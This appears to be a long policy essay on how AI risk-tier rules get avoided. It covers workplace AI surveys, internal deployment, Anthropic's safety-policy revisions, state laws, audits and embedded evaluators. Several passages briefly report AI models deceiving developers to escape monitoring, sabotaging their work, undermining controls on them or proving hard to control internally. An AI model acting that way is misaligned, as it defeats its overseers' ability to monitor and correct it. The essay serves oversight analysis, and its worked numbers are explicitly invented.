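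The model inside the tool might be a general-purpose language model that also writes poems and answers customers' questions. Classifying only the model would give all these uses the same tier. Classifying components would separate them, but the program that extracts facts from CVs might look clerical even if its mistakes determine who gets an interview. If the gate classifies the use, the tier follows from what the software does, which is rank applicants. Classifying the whole workflow would include everything between the application and the rejection letter, even the calendar that books interviews. The tier therefore tends to be too low when the unit is small and too high when it is large.

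The AI Act uses more than one unit. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a numerical cut-off like 50 employees or $50 million. Developers could bunch below it, but economists would struggle to measure this because their methods need hundreds or thousands of cases, and few companies train models with that much computation.

The high-risk tier depends mainly on purpose, so there is no numerical threshold to stay below. The nearest equivalent to bunching would be a surprisingly large share of hiring tools registered as "preparatory". That would be as ambiguous as the French spike, because tools that really are clerical, redesigned tools and wrongly described ones would all be registered the same way in the EU database.

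The usual response to splitting is *aggregation rules*, which require the assessor to add up related parts and classify the total. The European Commission's draft guidelines group parts by function, treating components that together influence a decision as one system. According to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consulting firm Management Solutions, the exceptions for minor tasks do not cover complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions.

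An agent might open each application, extract the qualifications, compare them with the job description and draft a reply. Together these steps amount to selecting candidates, even though each could pass for office work. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a working paper without data, argues more generally that a model that is low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes inside a larger decision process. Aggregating the steps by function catches this whether or not the developer meant to avoid the strict tier, so the authorities do not have to prove a motive. Having to prove one seems to be a weakness of the American merger rules.

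The environmental test would work less well for software. A logging road is useless without timber sales, but a CV reader is a good product by itself. Nearly every software component would pass as independent, including those a developer had separated only because of the rule.

### When aggregation over-classifies

Aggregation can put harmless parts in the strict tier along with the dangerous one. How much this adds to the burden depends on whether the duties apply once to the whole system or separately to each part. Suppose the agency's workflow has five components, of which one ranks applicants and the others convert files, remove duplicates, book interviews and send confirmations. If the components are classified separately, the ranking component carries a burden of 4 units and the others 1 unit each, for a total of 8. If all five have to meet the strict duties individually, the total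 rises to 20 units with little or no gain in safety. But if one strict assessment covers the whole workflow, the total might be not much more than 4 units, a smaller burden for the agency than separate classification.

When one part from the military list put a whole satellite in the strict tier, foreign manufacturers stopped using American parts. Nobody has shown that AI suppliers respond the same way, but the supplier of a harmless calendar program might refuse to let recruiters connect it to a ranking tool if doing so put the calendar in the strict tier.

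The dual-use list's allowance for low-value parts avoided some of this. A similar allowance would be hard to set for AI, because a ranking component might be 5% of the code and still determine the outcome of every application. It would also create a new threshold for developers to stay below.

Courts have had to limit aggregation too. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway in Utah whose environmental review already ran to some 3,600 pages. A lower court had called for more analysis of the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to assess the effects of these separate projects. Critics can reply that the railway was mainly meant to move oil, so where one project ends and another begins remains open to argument.

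For AI agents, that line may be especially hard to draw. An office agent might have access to 30 programs, only one of which holds job applications. If the assessor counts everything the agent can reach as part of the system, almost any capable office agent at a company that recruits staff could end up in the strict tier. If the assessor considers only one task at a time, they will miss harmful combinations. The European draft's test of material influence falls between the two, but it leaves some cases in doubt, such as an agent that offers some candidates earlier interviews than others. A regulator who settled every such case by choosing the larger system would apply a stricter default twice, first in deciding what belongs to the system and then in choosing its tier.

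## Using AI outside the approval process

A developer who splits a project may still submit the parts for approval, but an employee who uses an unapproved chatbot submits nothing. A developer who runs a powerful model internally often submits nothing either, because many rules apply only on release. An organisation that wrote its own rule can also rewrite it once it becomes too burdensome. Of these, only the employee is likely to be breaking a rule, possibly without knowing that it exists.

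### Employees and unapproved tools

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest surveys of AI use at work. The University of Melbourne produced it with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped pay for it, but the university's researchers ran it independently. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

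In the survey, Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how often they had "uploaded company information into a public AI tool". Of those who use AI at work, 48% had done so, 14% rarely and 34% at least sometimes. Gillespie and colleagues describe this information as sensitive, such as financial or customer data, but the question as worded in their chart isn't limited to sensitive information. A recruiter who had pasted a published job advertisement into a chatbot could truthfully have said yes. The employer might also have approved the public tool, so 48% isn't the share of employees who use unapproved AI.

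In an anonymous survey, almost half of the employees who use AI said they had done so in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines, and 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether this was allowed. Gillespie and colleagues think people may still have under-reported their misconduct. The data are from about 2024, so today's figures could be quite different.

### Whether strict rules are the cause

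The share of employees who had uploaded company information was highest where the employer had banned generative AI:

| Employer's policy on generative AI, according to the employee | Had uploaded company information |
|---|---|
| A ban | 67% |
| A policy that guides its use | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The table covers only employees who use AI, and a ban changes which employees those are. The table therefore doesn't show that strict rules backfire, though it may seem to at first. Gillespie and colleagues suggest more cautiously that bans may be ineffective, but that doesn't follow from the table either.

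Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm without a policy has 100 employees. Sixty use AI, and 20 of those 60 (33%) upload company information. The firm then bans AI. Forty-two of the users stop, and 12 of the remaining 18 (67%) upload company information. The share of users who upload has doubled, but their number has fallen from 20 to 12. The survey would count only the 18 who still use AI and leave out the 42 who obeyed the ban.

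Some firms may also have banned AI because they discovered that staff had leaked data. Firms with sensitive data may also be more likely both to have a policy and to employ people who handle such data all day. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't separate these explanations.

The survey also did not measure how organizations classified AI tools. A strict tier differs from a ban because it still allows a tool to be approved, and a policy that guides the use of AI could be strict or lenient. To attribute unapproved use to the stricter default, we would need to know that employees had a tool whose risk was uncertain, expected the approval process to put it in the strict tier, and went around the process for that reason.

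Another result is weak evidence against strictness as the main cause. After accounting for how often people use AI, Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between industries in inappropriate or complacent use. Banks and hospitals probably have stricter rules than estate agents, so we might expect their employees to break the rules more often. But the measure also includes habits such as putting less effort into work, which have little to do with approval.

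### Other explanations for unapproved use

Convenience is probably a major reason employees use AI outside the approval process. Of the employees who use AI at work, 70% use free public tools and 42% use tools their employer provides, so at least 12% use public tools despite having one from their employer. Employees can use a free chatbot without training or a request to the IT department, which even a light risk tier may require.

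Some employees have no approved tool to use. The survey has no figure for how many, but 58% of employees who use AI at work use no AI tools provided by their employer. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed in 2022, 54% of employees used AI at work that year, but only 34% said their organisation did. So at least about a fifth of employees were using AI before their employer, as far as they knew, had adopted any, and many of them may have had no approval process to avoid.

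Almost one in five employees also did not know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI. But they uploaded company information less often than employees who knew of a policy, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the highest rates in the table. Training may not be a simple remedy either. Of employees with some AI training, 63% reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46% of those without it, and the difference remained after accounting for how often they used AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who know more about AI may feel entitled to decide for themselves how to use it.

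An employer could learn which explanation is right by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What the employer changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict classification | Moves some doubtful tools to a lighter tier | Staff submit those tools for approval and use them less outside the process |
| Convenience | Makes the approved tool as quick to use as a public one | Unapproved use falls although the tiers stay the same |
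| Ignorance | Tells staff what the existing rules are | Unapproved use falls among those who did not know |
| No approved tool | Buys one for teams that have none | Unapproved use falls in those teams |

The employer would need to make each change in some offices before others. AI use is rising anyway, so comparing this year with last year would mix the effect of the change with that rise. The employer should count uploads per employee, not per AI user, to avoid the problem with the ban. Company network records would be more reliable than a questionnaire but would miss uploads from personal phones, so the employer would probably need both.

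The survey suggests that many employees use AI outside their employer's rules, much as some researchers begin studies without ethics approval. It provides little evidence that strict classification is the main cause, so the stricter default could be adding little to this unapproved use.

### Powerful models used only by their developer

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Developers often do this before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic also used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them.

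A model can be more dangerous inside the company that developed it than outside. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for internal research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software and start training new models, which a customer's chatbot can't do. However, its users are known employees rather than anonymous strangers.

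If only released models need approval, a developer can lawfully avoid the process by keeping a model internal. But developers have many other reasons to do this, such as testing the model or using it to write code and speed up their research without giving competitors access. Kwon and Casper find gaps in the law through which internal models could escape oversight, but this isn't evidence that strict release rules drive companies to use those gaps.

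Unlike releasing a model without approval, keeping it internal also prevents harm through outside users. In another invented example, a model without safeguards would cause 70 units of harm through outside users and 30 through the company's own use. Releasing it in a strict tier that prevents 80% of the outside harm would reduce the total to 44 units. Keeping it internal would reduce the total to 30, although the public would lose the benefits of using it. Keeping it internal would be more harmful only if the company then used the model so much more heavily, or so much less carefully, that internal harm exceeded 44 units.

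### Which laws reach internal use

California's law on powerful AI models, State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, treats release and internal use differently. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the duty to publish a transparency report on a new model does not apply to one that stays inside the company. Other duties cover internal use and apply to *large frontier developers*, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

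Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use and from models that get around its oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

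Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, whether or not they have released the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to The Paypers (November 2026), has similar rules for internal use. According to Kwon and Casper's comparison, it also requires quarterly summaries but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers must register, which helps the state know whom to watch but not which internal models they have. Neither state defines "extensively" or has an independent way to check what a company tells it.

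European law is less clear. The AI Act covers providers that put a system into service, including for their own use. Kwon and Casper think this probably covers internal deployment, while Pistillo calls the question open. Article 2(6) of the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The staffing agency could hardly use either exemption for a tool that its recruiters use every day, since choosing applicants isn't research. An AI laboratory that uses a model to help design the next one has a better argument, unless it also uses the model for other work.

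The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their supporting code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which suggests that its drafters had internal use in mind. But Kwon and Casper point out that a developer has to provide a detailed report on a model only when placing it on the market. For internal systems, regulators have to rely mainly on the developer's general safety framework.

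Under these laws, a developer that keeps a model internal avoids fewer requirements than it otherwise would, but it still avoids some of the most detailed disclosure. Outsiders also have difficulty noticing that a model has been kept internal, because it has no customers to complain about it and no independent researchers to test it. A regulator would need to know how many such models exist before it could calculate the retained share for them.

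### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Some employees of leading AI companies now want to keep the strongest models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

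These employees think the models are too dangerous to release even with the safeguards now available. If they are right, releasing the models would be a mistake, so this isn't evidence of over-classification. Mills also did not report that anyone wanted to keep a model internal to avoid release checks. The sources were anonymous, and some thought the problem could be solved.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents,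 including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A check required only before release would have come too late to prevent them.

### Anthropic's 2025 change to its security rule

A company that sets its own rules can keep a model in the strict tier but loosen the tier's requirements. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, excluded all "sophisticated insiders" as well as insiders compromised by a state, according to the company's log of policy changes.

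Critics thought the change might be large. Anthropic counted any employee with access to systems that process a model's weights as a sophisticated insider, and this group could include much of its technical staff. An outside criminal who took over such an employee's account might get the same access. The timing also made critics suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. The company argued that stolen weights add little to the risk of novices making weapons, which was the risk that had led it to adopt ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic may also have had temporary measures that met the old standard, but outsiders could not check this.

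Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who later led a rewrite of the whole policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. His account gives some support to the view that the old standard was too demanding. If it was, the problem was the burden of the strict tier rather than the decision to put Opus 4 in it.

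Rewriting a rule like this leaves the retained share at 100% but can lower the mitigation share. If a revision cut the strict tier's mitigation share in the running example from 80% to 60%, harm would rise from 200 units to 400, the same as if a quarter of the projects had left at random. That is still well below the light tier's 700 units, so a modest revision may do less harm than driving many developers away.

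Opus 4's release also drew attention to Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not fully kept this commitment. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its board has to approve any changes. The current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but without the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised.

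### Dropping the commitment to pause

In the original policy's more important promise, Anthropic committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company kept its ASL-3 protections but turned some of its stricter future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

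When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic explained the decision partly by a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the evidence did not show that the risk was high either. This made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act, in a political climate that already favoured growth over safety rules. Some of the safeguards for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic had considered defining those levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

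Karnofsky adds that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. This is unusually direct testimony that a tier with very burdensome consequences can distort the assessment that places models in it. But he was defending a change he had championed, and he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions, so his account is evidence of the pressure but does not show that any models were misclassified.

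Such pressure could have influenced the assessments. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, similar to the one the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. A company that only wanted to escape the burden would probably not have published this voluntarily.

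Karnofsky also describes how a heavy burden can weaken compliance without any change to the rule. People who have to carry out a safeguard they find unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. But he credits the same policy with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for weapons than they would otherwise have been. He concludes that a strict requirement works best when it is ambitious but achievable, which was true of ASL-3's protections against misuse but not of the higher levels.

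Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the rewrite as a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong version of that essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, take a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise that the company would not keep. The old policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The researchers welcome the new risk reports, though Anthropic still largely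 judges itself. But they think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

The old commitment might have been especially hard to keep alongside a stricter default. If Anthropic had treated the higher thresholds as it treated ASL-3, each threshold's requirements would have applied as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model had crossed it. Anthropic could then have had to pause for a danger that nobody had shown to exist. This is an inference from the policy's structure, since Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed those thresholds. It suggests that a company may accept a stricter default when it can manage the next tier's requirements,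 as Anthropic could with ASL-3, but rewrite the rule when those requirements could stop its business.

SB 53 makes changes to safety frameworks more visible by requiring a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state does not have to approve the change. The developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, which gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, according to Williams and Freund, so it can keep more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy.

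## Classification rules that could reduce avoidance

Anthropic could rewrite its own policy when the requirements became too heavy, but most developers face rules written by others and can only comply or avoid them. A regulator could reduce the reasons for avoidance by adding an intermediate tier, setting end dates for strict classifications, issuing fast rulings, auditing self-declared systems at random, or protecting developers who ask questions and admit mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried any of these changes on AI and measured avoidance before and after, so the evidence comes from other fields and from calculation.

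### An intermediate tier

In the retained-share test, a tier's overall protection is the share of projects that go through it multiplied by the share of harm its safeguards prevent. An intermediate tier has weaker safeguards than the strict one, but its lower burden may keep more developers at the gate. The last row of this invented comparison keeps the strict tier and enforces it better:

| Rule for doubtful projects | Harm prevented if a project stays | Projects that stay | Harm prevented overall |
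|---|---|---|---|
| Light tier | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Strict tier | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Intermediate tier | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Strict tier, stronger enforcement | 80% | 75% | 60% |

With ordinary enforcement, the intermediate tier prevents the most harm. The strict tier prevents more if over 71.25% of projects stay in it (0.57 ÷ 0.8).

Counting the developers' burden as well as the harm can favour the intermediate tier. In the running example, the 100 doubtful projects would do 1,000 units of harm if unchecked, and the strict tier places a burden of 4 units on each developer. If the intermediate tier's burden is 2 units, its total of harm and burden is 620 units. The strict tier's total is 760 if it keeps 60% of projects and 700 if it keeps 75%, and it would have to keep more than 95% to have a lower total than the intermediate tier. But if the intermediate tier's burden is 3 units, its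 total rises to 715, and the strict tier again needs to keep only more than 71.25% of projects.

These figures assume that a random mix of projects leaves the intermediate tier. If all five that leave are dangerous, 700 units of harm remain, the same as if every project had gone into the light tier. The new tier may also attract developers of clearly dangerous systems who would otherwise have accepted the strict one. Each developer who switches adds 20 units of harm, so five would outweigh the 90 units that the intermediate tier prevents.

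Expedited ethics review is an intermediate tier of this kind, and at some institutions it is no faster than full review. A middle tier may therefore save developers little time if the same office handles it in the same way. Nobody has measured whether expedited review keeps researchers from avoiding their ethics boards. There is a similar gap in the evidence on the 2014 satellite reform, which moved products to a list with lighter controls.

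### A strict classification with an end date

A developer may tolerate the strict tier for a year but not for the life of a product. An end date is meant to raise the strict tier's retained share without weakening its safeguards while they apply. Suppose the staffing agency's burden is spread evenly over ten years, and its tool moves to the light tier after one year if a test finds no danger. The burden falls from 4 units to 1.3. Approval is worth 1 unit to the agency, so going through the gate leaves a net burden of 0.3 units, compared with the 1.5 units it would lose on average by bypassing the gate. The agency therefore submits its tool, and would do so even if the test came after four years.

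A developer who knows that a tool is dangerous expects to fail the test, so they still face a net burden of 3 units and still leave. An end date therefore mostly brings back harmless projects. Their return prevents no harm, though the end date also saves money for harmless projects that never left. An end date protects the public more when developers don't know how dangerous their own systems are, because some dangerous projects will then come back too.

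Caputo and colleagues recommend something similar for the most advanced models. A company would assign a model to a preliminary tier before training, using forecasts based on its computing power, data and design. It would then test the model during training, after each main stage, and again after release if the model or the threats around it changed. In higher tiers, the company would need more proof to shrink the safety buffer. This is expert advice on managing risk, without evidence on whether developers would be more willing to take part.

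An end date on a strict classification can mean either that the classification expires or that someone must retest the system. Expiry is dangerous when the assessor is late, because an untested system moves to the less strict category automatically and the developer gains by supplying evidence slowly. If a retest is required, a late assessor can make a temporary classification permanent. Developers have some reason to doubt a regulator's deadlines, because the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

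### Fast, binding rulings

An official ruling can tell a developer which tier applies before the developer has spent much on the project. This raises the share of developers who stay if others are leaving because they fear the strict tier or a long wait. It does little to keep those who already know they belong in the strict tier. The ruling also has to bind the authority, so that it cannot penalize a developer who described the system truthfully and relied on the ruling.

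The long-delayed rare-disease study and the magnet sale that an American company refused both suggest that quick rulings matter, but they don't show how many developers faster rulings would bring back.

A hurried office will make more mistakes. Suppose it catches only 5 of the 10 dangerous projects and wrongly puts 18 harmless ones in the strict tier. If 40% of the developers with a strict ruling leave, as under the strict tier in the table, the total cost is 742 units, slightly less than the 760 without rulings. But harm rises from 520 units to 610, because the other five dangerous projects now have official permission to use the light tier. If the office catches 9 of the 10, the total cost falls to 676 units, but harm is 538 units, still higher than without rulings. In this example, rulings lower the total cost mainly by reducing burden.

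Officials who get blamed only for harmful approvals may also choose the strict tier whenever a deadline approaches, which gives the developer an unwelcome answer sooner. The agency may update its software every month, so the ruling would need to specify which changes require a new ruling. Otherwise, the agency could get approval for a program that reads certificates and later change it to rank applicants.

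### Self-declared low risk with random audits

Another option is to let developers declare that a doubtful system is low-risk, and to audit a random sample of the declarations. Developers of harmless systems then have little reason to leave, so the retained share should rise. The mitigation share could fall, however, because a dangerous system falsely declared low-risk gets only the light tier's safeguards.

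A false declaration saves the developer 3 units unless an auditor catches it. A developer who is caught pays the fine of 10 units and must still meet the strict duties. Lying therefore stops being worthwhile once auditors catch more than 23% of false declarations (3 ÷ 13). If audits detect only half of the false declarations they examine, the regulator has to audit 46% of systems. With a fine of 57 units and perfect audits, auditing 5% of systems would be enough.

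If all ten developers of dangerous projects tell the truth and accept the strict tier, the total cost is 330 units, as low as with a perfect test. If all ten lie and auditors catch one, the total is 753 units, excluding the fine and the cost of the audits. This is about the same as the total under the strict tier when 40% of projects leave, but with more harm and less burden.

The AI Act partly resembles this system because providers assess themselves, but it does not require authorities to audit a fixed share of the exceptions providers claim. Some French employers under-reported their workforce, which is a reason for concern about unchecked declarations.

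Random audits don't depend on complaints, and they would let the regulator estimate what share of declarations are false, which nobody knows now. If auditors checked 100 randomly chosen declarations and found 8 false ones, the regulator could estimate that roughly 4% to 15% of all declarations were false. The estimate would not cover developers who never filed a declaration.

### Protection for developers who ask or disclose early

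A developer who has already bypassed the gate has a reason to stay outside, because coming back means admitting a violation. Waiving the fine for those who come forward could raise the retained share. But the waiver alone would not bring back the staffing agency, which would still face a net burden of 3 units in the strict tier, compared with an average cost of 1.5 units for staying outside. A developer whose tool needed only the light tier would return, because the value of approval covers that tier's burden. The waiver should therefore work best for violations that are least burdensome to correct.

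The record of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fits this prediction. Since the mid-1990s, the EPA has waived the part of a fine that reflects a violation's seriousness if a company finds the violation independently of any inspection or investigation, reports it promptly and corrects it.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that companies can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but fear that what they find will count against them. They compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those that regulators had found. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. In a 2002 version of the study, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues concluded that the policy had encouraged some companies to audit themselves, but that the typical violation it uncovered was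 relatively minor.

Paperwork violations may be easier to find, and companies may correct some serious violations without telling anyone. Either would produce the same pattern. Studies disagree about whether inspections make companies more likely to disclose, so it isn't clear how much the policy depends on the fear of getting caught.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, are more favourable. They found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concluded that these companies had deserved lighter enforcement. Their earlier working paper found a decline in abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which was clear at facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of one at facilities with a history of problems. If the same is true of AI, a regulator who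 inspects every self-disclosing developer less often will relax checks on some of the wrong ones.

By the late 2000s, the policy had attracted only a tiny percentage of companies, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). SEJ also found no public evaluation of the policy's overall effectiveness from at least the previous eight years.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation has a more widely used system. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly survived, but the warning never reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to their own regulator, so NASA, as a neutral party, took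 over collecting the reports the following year.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, though it can still record the violation. Accidents and crimes are not protected. NASA's reporting programme has collected more than two million reports.

That number shows people are willing to report, but doesn't measure safety. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often a hazard occurs. Better aircraft, training and warning systems made flying safer over the same decades, so the programme's effect on accidents is hard to isolate.

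A similar body for AI could collect reports about systems that bypassed a gate and warn other developers about the faults. This would recover some of the information lost through avoidance, even if those systems never went through the gate. Companies may be harder to persuade to report than pilots, who could die in an accident themselves and have no trade secrets to protect.

Protection for self-reported violations fails if it covers deliberate ones, because a developer can then launch first and confess when an investigation seems likely. The EPA's rule on independent discovery and the FAA's limit to unintentional violations both guard against this. Questions about classification need narrower protection. If the agency asks which tier its tool belongs in, the authority could promise not to use the question as evidence of wrongdoing, but could still penalise the agency for launching the tool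 without an assessment.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Rulings, declarations and protected reports all depend on what developers choose to bring forward. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company, can examine models the company has never submitted. Without changing any risk tier, they can raise the share of models that are assessed. They are practical only for the few companies with the most powerful models, because there are too many other companies, such as staffing agencies, to station evaluators at each one.

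Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The essay adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

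In October 2026, Anthropic went further with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The six METR employees have company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls within them.

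The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research. An outside evaluator thus publicly questioned a developer's own classification, which would not have happened with self-assessment alone.

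Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR published the review alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted evidence.

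### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower than the promise suggested:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
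- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and compares Goodfire's role to contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any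 substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on publication matter more for avoidance. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models, which are the ones a release check misses. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone with authority will see them. OpenAI can also refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report each refusal.

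Both companies' arrangements are voluntary, so a company that came to dislike its evaluators could presumably narrow their access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic has set itself a 15 December deadline to propose how governments could support such evaluators. Until a law guarantees access, embedded evaluators can make a regulator less dependent on what developers submit, but only while developers cooperate.

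### The case for stronger enforcement

An intermediate tier, a lenient ruling or an unchecked declaration may keep developers of harmless systems from avoiding classification, but it may also put dangerous systems in a lighter tier when their developers would have accepted the strict one. This under-classification is hard to notice because the paperwork is complete. Lighter rules can do harm, as the exempt dialysis mergers probably did to patients.

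On this view, the regulator should make leaving more expensive and keep the strict tier as it is. The invented comparison supports this if inspectors can find the dangerous projects. If 60% of projects are in the strict tier and the leavers are a random mix, four of the ten dangerous projects are outside it. If inspectors bring back 15 projects, including those four, harm falls to 200 units and the total cost to 500. The intermediate tier's total is 620 units, so the strict tier does better as long as inspections cost less than 120 units. If the 15 are a random mix instead, the strict tier's total is 700 units, which is higher than the intermediate tier's.

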